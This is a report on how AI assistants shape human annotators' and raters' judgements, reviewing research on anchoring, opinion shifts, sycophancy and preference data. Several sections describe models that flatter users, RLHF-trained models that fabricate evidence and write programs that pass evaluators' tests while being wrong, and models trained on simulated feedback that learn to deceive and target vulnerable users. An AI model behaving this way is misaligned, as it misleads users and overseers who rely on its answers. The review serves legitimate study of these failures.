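Raters who saw only evidence were no less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong, so there is no sign here that they adopted its errors. Evidence can still mislead if the model picks quotations that support a false claim. The benefit of showing evidence may not last, so a developer would need to keep testing whether the interface helps. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped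 on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Payment and effort had smaller effects in the experiment with emissions tables. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy. When workers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but raised fewer false alarms. Projects commonly require such corrections, and they might catch more mistakes with a separate button for reporting an error without fixing it. Workers who were more sceptical of AI also caught more errors.

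#### Answering before seeing the suggestion

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators for their own answer before showing them the model's suggestion. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they receive advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence. In simple decision tasks, such methods reduced people's reliance on faulty recommendations more dependably than explanations did. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the answer-first approach in annotation, but did not test it themselves.

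These mixed results concern the final decisions people make after seeing the advice. An annotation project can also keep the annotator's first answer. The suggestion for that item cannot have affected it, because she answered before the suggestion appeared. The developer can use the revised labels where accuracy matters most and the original ones to test the model.

In the project described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled lines of text in several languages by what they reveal about the speaker, and saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. An expert then reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. The model found some labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian. The project shows that this order is practical, but it did not compare it with showing suggestions first, so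 it did not measure how much anchoring the order prevents.

Reviewing only disagreements can still inflate the model's score. Suppose the annotator labels 80 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly, the model labels 85 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They should disagree on about 29 items and both be wrong on about three. If the expert resolves every disagreement correctly, 97 labels are right. But the model also made the three remaining errors, so it scores 88% against the corrected labels, although its true accuracy is 85%. Sending the expert a random sample of the items on which the annotator and the model agreed would reveal such errors.

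If annotators see the model's answer after every item, they may learn which answers it tends to give, and their own first answers to later items may start to resemble the model's. Showing the suggestions only after a whole batch is complete avoids this within the batch. But annotators then can't learn from the model's good suggestions as they work, which may reduce accuracy somewhat when the list of labels is difficult.

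## How assistants change people's opinions and writing

An assistant influences annotators if they pick up the model's habits and keep them when working without it. Researchers have looked for such changes in people's opinions, judgments of faces and word choice. But some of the best-known results come from text that people wrote while using the assistant, so they may reflect copying rather than influence.

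### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Two other groups saw suggestions whenever they paused and could accept them word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to argue in one group that social media is good and in the other that it is bad.

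Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The average opinion in a post moved by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Some of this shift came from convenience, because people who finished in under 160 seconds moved further than average. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

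Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Opinions moved less than half as far as the posts did, so apparently much of what the assistant added to the text did not become the writer's own view.

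Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because they worried that people asked beforehand would stick to the view they had just stated. They found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An annotator's memory of what she thought before using an assistant is therefore a poor baseline.

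Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments explain only part of the shift.

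About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions also shifted. This result is harder to explain away because people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant to begin with.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of participants who received biased suggestions moved towards that bias, while the control group's did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias in advance and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Most people called the suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied that the assistant had affected their thinking, so asking annotators whether AI has influenced them is unlikely to reveal much.

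The weeks in this experiment passed between the baseline measurement and the writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the shift only in the short term, and how long it lasts may depend on its cause, which they could not identify. The assistant's arguments may have been fresh in people's minds, in which case the shift should fade as people forget them. Or people may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, in which case the shift could last until something prompts them to think again.

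In both projects, the researchers set the assistant up to take one side. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out how much a model could shift people's opinions, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary assistant not told to argue for standardised tests would presumably have a weaker effect in a single session, but people use ordinary assistants far more often.

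### Learning a system's errors

It's hard to say whether a changed opinion on social media is an error. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used tasks with right answers. In one, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but 50 people who did the task alone called 53% of all the sets sad.

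Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 labels, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The labels were inconsistent, and a network that can't find a reliable pattern improves its guesses by favouring the more common answer. Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as sad. Preference data are noisy too, so a small bias shared by annotators could grow in a similar way when a model has to choose one answer.

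A new group of 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then another 300 with the biased network. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They called 49.9% of the sets sad when judging alone. With the network, they called 56.3% sad on average in their first answers, before seeing the network's answer for that set, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

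This is the answer-first procedure described earlier, and it did not prevent influence. Across 300 items, people learned the network's bias and applied it to faces before seeing the network's answers.

People who saw another person's answers instead showed no such drift, but those answers were also less biased than the network's, so there was less bias to pick up. When Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as an AI system's, people drifted from 49.0% to 54.6%. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, people drifted less than when they were told the answers came from an AI. The network's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI both seem to have contributed to the drift.

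An algorithm's influence can also improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to each person's starting point, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

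In both tasks the system was still giving its answers between items. In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested people after removing the AI's output entirely. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced a white man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. Participants picked the likeliest financial manager from six photographs of people of different race and gender, looked at some of the generated images, then repeated the task without them. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. The second test came in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot call for research on how long such effects last.

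*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* studies a situation closer to an annotator's. Participants sorted simulated medical images with help from a fictitious AI system that made consistent mistakes. When they then did the same task without help, they still showed the system's bias.

Whether an assistant strengthens or weakens people's stereotypes depends on the system. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged them reversed the effect. The effect was very large (partial η² = 0.60, or 60% of the variation that other factors did not explain), but participants still had the descriptions when they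 chose, so the effect may not have lasted once the descriptions were gone.

### Text written or edited with an assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others saw short suggestions from GPT-4o. The model often suggested pizza or sushi when people wrote about food, and it suggested Christmas when they wrote about festivals.

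The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). They also compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than it brought American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12).

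A simple classifier identified the author's country 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, which didn't require naming a food or a festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. AI corrected a similar amount of grammar in both countries, so better grammar does not explain the convergence. However, the similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

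Agarwal and colleagues took all these measurements while participants had the assistant on. About 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans' came directly from suggestions, so much of the convergence may be the model's own text appearing in both sets. The participants didn't write another essay afterwards without the assistant, so the experiment can't show that anyone's style had changed.

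Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar pattern in arguments. They asked 100 people on Prolific to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 27 let the model write much of the essay. Another model classified these 27 people's essays as neutral 69% more often than the control group's. The 27 said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied as the control group.

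The other 28 used the model for information or advice, or not at all, and their essays resembled the control group's. This is encouraging for feedback from annotators who look things up but write their own answers. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the ones who let it write. That would partly explain why those essays were neutral. The experiment did not compare the essays with a separate record of what their writers believed.

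A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after comments from an expert. They had three models revise the original drafts with the same comments. The students made small changes in various directions, whereas the models made larger changes that all moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

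The models often changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) focuses on changes like the deletion of "perhaps", which distort how certain a statement sounds. Researchers have also begun to study the effect on readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats the distortion as a systematic difference in how writers and their views come across. If an annotator has a model tidy her explanation of a rating, the developer may misread her judgement even though she reached it alone.

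Abdulhai and colleagues also examined real peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. A detector classified 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-written, although the organisers had forbidden this. On papers with one human and one AI-written review, the AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. They also focused less on clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate their work might be more lenient anyway, so the model may not account for the whole difference in scores. Even so, these reviewers were copying AI output in a task much like an annotator's. The comparison doesn't show how they would score a paper on their own.

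### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Outside experiments, researchers can't observe a world without ChatGPT, so they have to estimate what it would look like. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) uses a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers counted how many of 14.4 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and June 2024 contained each word.

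For each word, they drew a straight line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. For example, if a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022, the expected figure for 2024 is 2.3%, and anything above that is excess. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

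Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words, to include those that used other words typical of language models. The share of such abstracts was 11.1 percentage points higher than expected. A separate list of ten common words gave an excess of 11.0 points. The researchers concluded that authors had used language models on at least 10% of abstracts in 2024. The true share could be higher, because a model can also write an abstract with none of the listed words.

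The timing of the change leaves little doubt that ChatGPT and similar models caused it. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. Many words rose far above their expected frequency because of the pandemic, but nearly all were about the pandemic, such as "lockdown", whereas the excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic.

The step from excess words to AI-processed abstracts is less secure, because it assumes that people who wrote without AI kept their old habits. Let s be the share of abstracts that went through a model, a the share of those that contain a listed word, q the expected share, and h the rise in such words among authors who wrote unaided. Then

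excess = s × (a − q) + (1 − s) × h.

If h is zero, an excess of 11 points means that s is at least 11%, because a − q can't be more than 1. If unaided authors had picked up the same words and h were four points, the lower bound would be only about 7%, even though the count of abstracts would be the same. Extending the trend from 2021 and 2022 removes changes that were already under way, but it can't show whether authors pasted the words from an assistant or picked them up and wrote them unaided, because both began after ChatGPT came out.

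Authors can also hide their AI use from this method by deleting the tell-tale words. The excess use of these words was at most 4 points in Britain and Australia and over 15 in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use models just as often but notice and remove the unnatural words.

### ChatGPT's words in speech

People can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, substantially revised in 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. They trained a classifier to recognise unscripted speech from the audio and kept 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

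They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how word use would have changed without ChatGPT. For "delve", they combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT does not particularly favour, weighting them to best match how often speakers used "delve" before November 2022. The same weighted combination after that date shows how often speakers would probably have used "delve". They matched words by frequency rather than meaning, because ChatGPT might also have changed how often people use a synonym such as "explore".

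Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more frequent in science and technology podcasts than the mixture predicted (confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, though the education figure was just short of statistical significance. It was a weak 9% in a sample from all categories, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,000 machine-learning talks and concluded that the effect on speaking was only beginning to emerge.

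The rise in "delve" reversed around mid-2024, when OpenAI made a newer model free and the public was learning to associate the word with AI. By the most recent months in the data, use of "delve" had fallen 15% below the prediction in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their predicted levels. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

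Yakura and colleagues also shifted the supposed release date to 28 earlier points and found no comparable rise, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Their evidence that speakers absorbed the words is weaker, because the classifier for unscripted speech is only about 90% accurate. Suppose one in ten of the remaining episodes was scripted after all, and "delve" was five times as common as expected in those scripts. The overall rise would then be

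0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4,

or 40%, even if nobody's spontaneous speech had changed. The true share of scripts could be higher or lower, since it depends on how many there were to begin with.

There is also no record of which podcast speakers used ChatGPT. A speaker might have learned "delve" from a chatbot, from an AI-written article or from another podcast. The route may not matter for independence, because an annotator who has never used an assistant could still pick up its habits from people who have. A developer therefore could not keep a group of annotators independent simply by recruiting people who don't use AI.

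In roughly the same months of 2024, "delve" was 1.4 times as common as predicted in science podcasts, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected in abstracts. If scientists' unaided writing changed about as much as podcasters' speech, learned habit explains very little of the excess in the abstracts, and Kobak and colleagues were right to attribute most of it to direct AI use. Habit might explain more of the excess in text from 2026, after two more years of exposure to AI.

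In a preregistered experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot alone can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a guessing game in which a chatbot described pictures. For each object, it used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Because the chatbot's words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference.

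### An annotator with no AI open

The table shows how soon after contact with AI each experiment measured its effect.

| Experiment | What changed | AI absent at measurement? | Time since contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions, by d ≈ 0.2 | Yes | Minutes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions, by nearly half a point out of five | Yes | Short term only |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | First answers, from 50% to 61% "sad" | Only until the person had answered | One item |
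| Glickman and Sharot, managers | Choice of a white man, from 32% to 38% | Yes | Same session |
| Yakura and colleagues | Chatbot's word 58%, alternative 23% | Yes | At least three minutes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Similarity of essays, by d = 0.44 | No | None |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Neutral essays, up 69% among heavy users | No | None |

These results are strong evidence that closing the assistant does not by itself make an annotator's work independent. If she labels one batch with suggestions and the next without, her unaided answers may well reflect what she learned in the first batch. The evidence is much weaker for someone who last used ChatGPT for something unrelated, such as planning a holiday the day before. In most of these experiments the subject or task stayed the same, so they don't show that advice on one subject changes judgement on another.

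Even a small shift could matter if many annotators share it. Suppose annotators are evenly divided between two answers and their leanings follow a bell curve. Shifting everyone's leaning by 0.2 standard deviations, about the effect Jakesch and colleagues found on opinions, changes the split from 50–50 to 58–42. A reward model that fits this split scores the favoured answer 0.32 higher, compared with 0.12 for the earlier three-point shift. If the assistant had shifted only a quarter of the annotators, the split would be 52–48.

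Annotators may also react against AI. Use of "delve" has dropped below its predicted level, which suggests that some speakers now avoid the word. An annotator working without AI might mark down a good answer because it sounds like ChatGPT, and her errors would then still depend on how ChatGPT writes.

A developer could reduce the risk by leaving time between assisted and unassisted work, but the length of the gap would be a guess. Three minutes was too short in the word experiment, and none of these studies tested people again the next day.

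## How assistants shape the ratings people give them

Writing assistants can shift people's opinions on the topic they are writing about. Ratings are more exposed to this influence because the rater has just read the answer she is judging. If the answer changed her beliefs or mood, her rating reflects that change, and training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever caused the change.

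### From the answer to the reward

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right. She asks an assistant. Its arguments make her 70% sure she was right if it takes her side, but only 60% sure she was wrong if it takes her sister's. She rates an answer by how likely it seems to be correct, so she gives the flattering answer 0.7 and the frank one 0.6.

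Before reading the answers, she would have scored either verdict 0.5. Both scores rose above that because the answers persuaded her, and the flattering answer's score rose more because she found it easier to believe. The scores don't depend on who was at fault. Over thousands of such conversations, reinforcement learning would teach the model to take the user's side. The same would happen if the flattering answer only cheered her up without changing her beliefs.

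A persuasive answer can convince a rater that it is correct when it isn't. She still wants correct answers, so she would lower her rating if someone showed her the error. Long use of an assistant might instead change her standards, for example by leading her to value reassurance over accuracy. Pointing out errors would not change her rating then, because it reflects what she now wants. A developer can find mistaken ratings by checking a sample against the facts, but to find a changed standard it has to compare the rater's judgements with other people's or with her own earlier ones.

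### Agreement in preference data

Researchers found signs of sycophancy in preference data well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a person preferred an answer, holding the other features constant.

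Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. People also favoured truthful answers, but a model trained on such data can still learn to agree with a user who is wrong if agreement is rewarded more than the truth.

Users are often right, however, and then a good answer should agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can contain pressure to agree, depending on the subject and how the annotators worked, but does not uniformly teach flattery.

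This makes sycophancy in preference data look like a smaller problem than the 2023 analysis suggested, though training can amplify small preferences. Neither analysis shows that using an assistant changed what raters prefer. People liked being agreed with long before chatbots existed, and neither dataset shows how the same people would have chosen before they used one. The bias may therefore start with the raters and pass to the model.

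### Evaluators misled by a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. It compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

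For the stories, the team trained the model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Students in a pilot usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

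The trained models were hardly more correct than before, but evaluators approved of them more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
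| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the stories with either version of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained model defended wrong choices more consistently and made up more convincing evidence for them. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% but was easier to recognise as wrong.

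These evaluators were mistaken, and there is no evidence that their standards had changed. They were trying to recognise correct answers throughout. The same people judged outputs from both versions without knowing which was which, and most of them judged the trained version's outputs less accurately.

#### A challenge to the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll looked at the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against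 the story.

The critics repeated the training run based on general preferences, one of the original three, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the evaluation with people. They also found that the training program had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that task.

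Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper does not mention the cuts.

The objections weaken the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models more than they weaken the evaluators' results. Paid, careful people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever led it to write them. But a developer who gives the model and the reward model enough information to recognise a right answer may see much less of this. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports that possibility. When they rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

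### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from users. They accept that training on users' reactions has already given systems in public use an incentive to mislead people. One of Chandna's colleagues, Micah Carroll, had helped study this risk in simulations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

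An example shows why training would favour such targeting. Suppose 60% of users approve of honest answers, and manipulation raises approval to 95% among the vulnerable 2% but lowers it to 50% among everyone else. Manipulating all users would reduce overall approval by about nine points, while manipulating only the vulnerable ones would raise it by 0.7 points. A developer who watches average approval would see a tiny improvement, and a random check of 50 conversations would include only one vulnerable user on average.

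The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what behavior training can produce when some users reward manipulation. They don't show how many real people would reward it, or whether a manipulated person's standards stay changed.

#### What OpenAI concluded about GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case involving real users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

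In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely amplified the shift. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memories of earlier conversations, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

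A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one stays exactly the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.8, while users' thumbs give them 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs carry a weight w, the total reward for an answer is

(1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs.

With w = 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.78. With w = 0.4, they score 0.72 and 0.76, so training starts to favour flattery. In this example, the order changes at w = 1/3. A developer could therefore increase the weight on users' feedback in several steps without obvious harm, until one more step made the model flatter people.

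OpenAI's account does not compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its view of how much those ratings contributed is a judgement. That judgement is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the role of a signal it had chosen to add.

None of OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the expert testers who felt uneasy were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and block a launch over behavioural problems even if trials with users looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which could help only if users come to regret flattering advice.

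### Advice about personal conflicts

Research on advice suggests that people stay pleased, at least for the length of an experiment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, and finds that they did so about 50% more often than people did. The team selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average.

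Two experiments then tested the effects on people recruited through Prolific. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read an AI answer that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable.

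Participants answered most questions on scales from one to seven. The table shows how much higher or lower they scored with the sycophantic assistant than with the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
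| Intention to use the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People who talked to the sycophantic assistant about their own conflicts became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or change, and they rated its answers more highly. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version of the study in *Science* in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusions.

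The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the experiments had no neutral assistant. Part of each difference may come from the critical assistant, which told people that they had behaved unacceptably, perhaps wrongly in some cases. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody can say which participants were mistaken about their own behaviour. In the first, the researchers could compare participants' judgments with the forum's verdict, and those who read the sycophantic answer moved away from that verdict.

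It is also unclear why participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher. They may have liked its answers because it had convinced them, or because they enjoyed hearing that they were right. The researchers measured beliefs and ratings at the same time, after the conversation, and did not separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters for training, because the sycophantic answer gets the higher rating in both cases.

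Participants rated the sycophantic assistant's answers about their own conflicts 0.46 points higher than the critical assistant's, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. With about 400 people per group, that interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic assistant would be higher than one of the critical assistant about 59% of the time. A reward model that fitted a 59% preference would score the sycophantic answer 0.36 higher, three times the advantage from the three-point shift discussed earlier. The advantage should usually be smaller in real preference data, which compare answers from models that nobody has told to take sides.

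Participants did not reliably notice the problem. They described the assistant as objective or fair about equally often whether it was sycophantic or critical. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. Rewarding repeat visits instead of immediate approval would not solve the problem, because the sycophantic assistant also made people more inclined to come back.

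### What people say they want and what they reward

Ratings can differ from raters' own priorities even when nobody flatters them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important they found qualities such as factuality, safety, helpfulness and creativity in an AI's answers. They then talked to AI models and rated up to four answers to the same opening message from 1 to 100.

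Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer's text and compared answers to the same message, controlling for which model wrote each one. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. For the same increase in other features, ratings were 3.7 points higher for relevance to the message, 1.9 points higher for lists and headings, and 2.1 points lower for language typical of refusals. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

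Participants who said an attribute mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature designed to measure it. But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that attribute. Their stated priorities therefore helped predict their ratings, while most of the text features were poor measures of people's impressions. For example, the number of figures and names in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual it seemed.

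People rated longer answers as more factual and informative. A rater who wants accurate answers could therefore favor longer ones because they look more factual. If a longer answer is no more accurate, she has misjudged it, but she is still trying to reward accuracy. Nobody checked the answers' accuracy, so we can't tell from the data how often this happened. Longer answers may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

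Participants' more specific requests predicted their ratings better. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. To find out whether raters are rewarding length more than they would endorse, a developer could ask them about length directly instead of asking whether they value helpfulness.

#### Evidence for changed standards

None of these studies shows that an assistant changed the standards by which people rate answers. Wen and colleagues documented raters' mistakes, and the preference data record tastes that people may always have had. Cheng and colleagues come closest, because their participants' views of their own conduct changed. But each participant judged only one conflict and one assistant. If a participant's standards had changed, her ratings of other answers about other people's conflicts should change too, and the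 study did not test this.

Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between experienced and inexperienced users in how well their stated priorities matched their ratings. This is weak evidence against a change in users' standards, since an assistant could alter a person's priorities and ratings together. They also cite a follow-up, PRISM-X, which re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later. If those people re-rated the answers they rated in 2023, researchers could see whether heavy users' standards had changed more than light users'. But heavy users might have changed for other reasons, so a convincing test would randomly assign people to different assistants for several weeks.

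### What user feedback still adds

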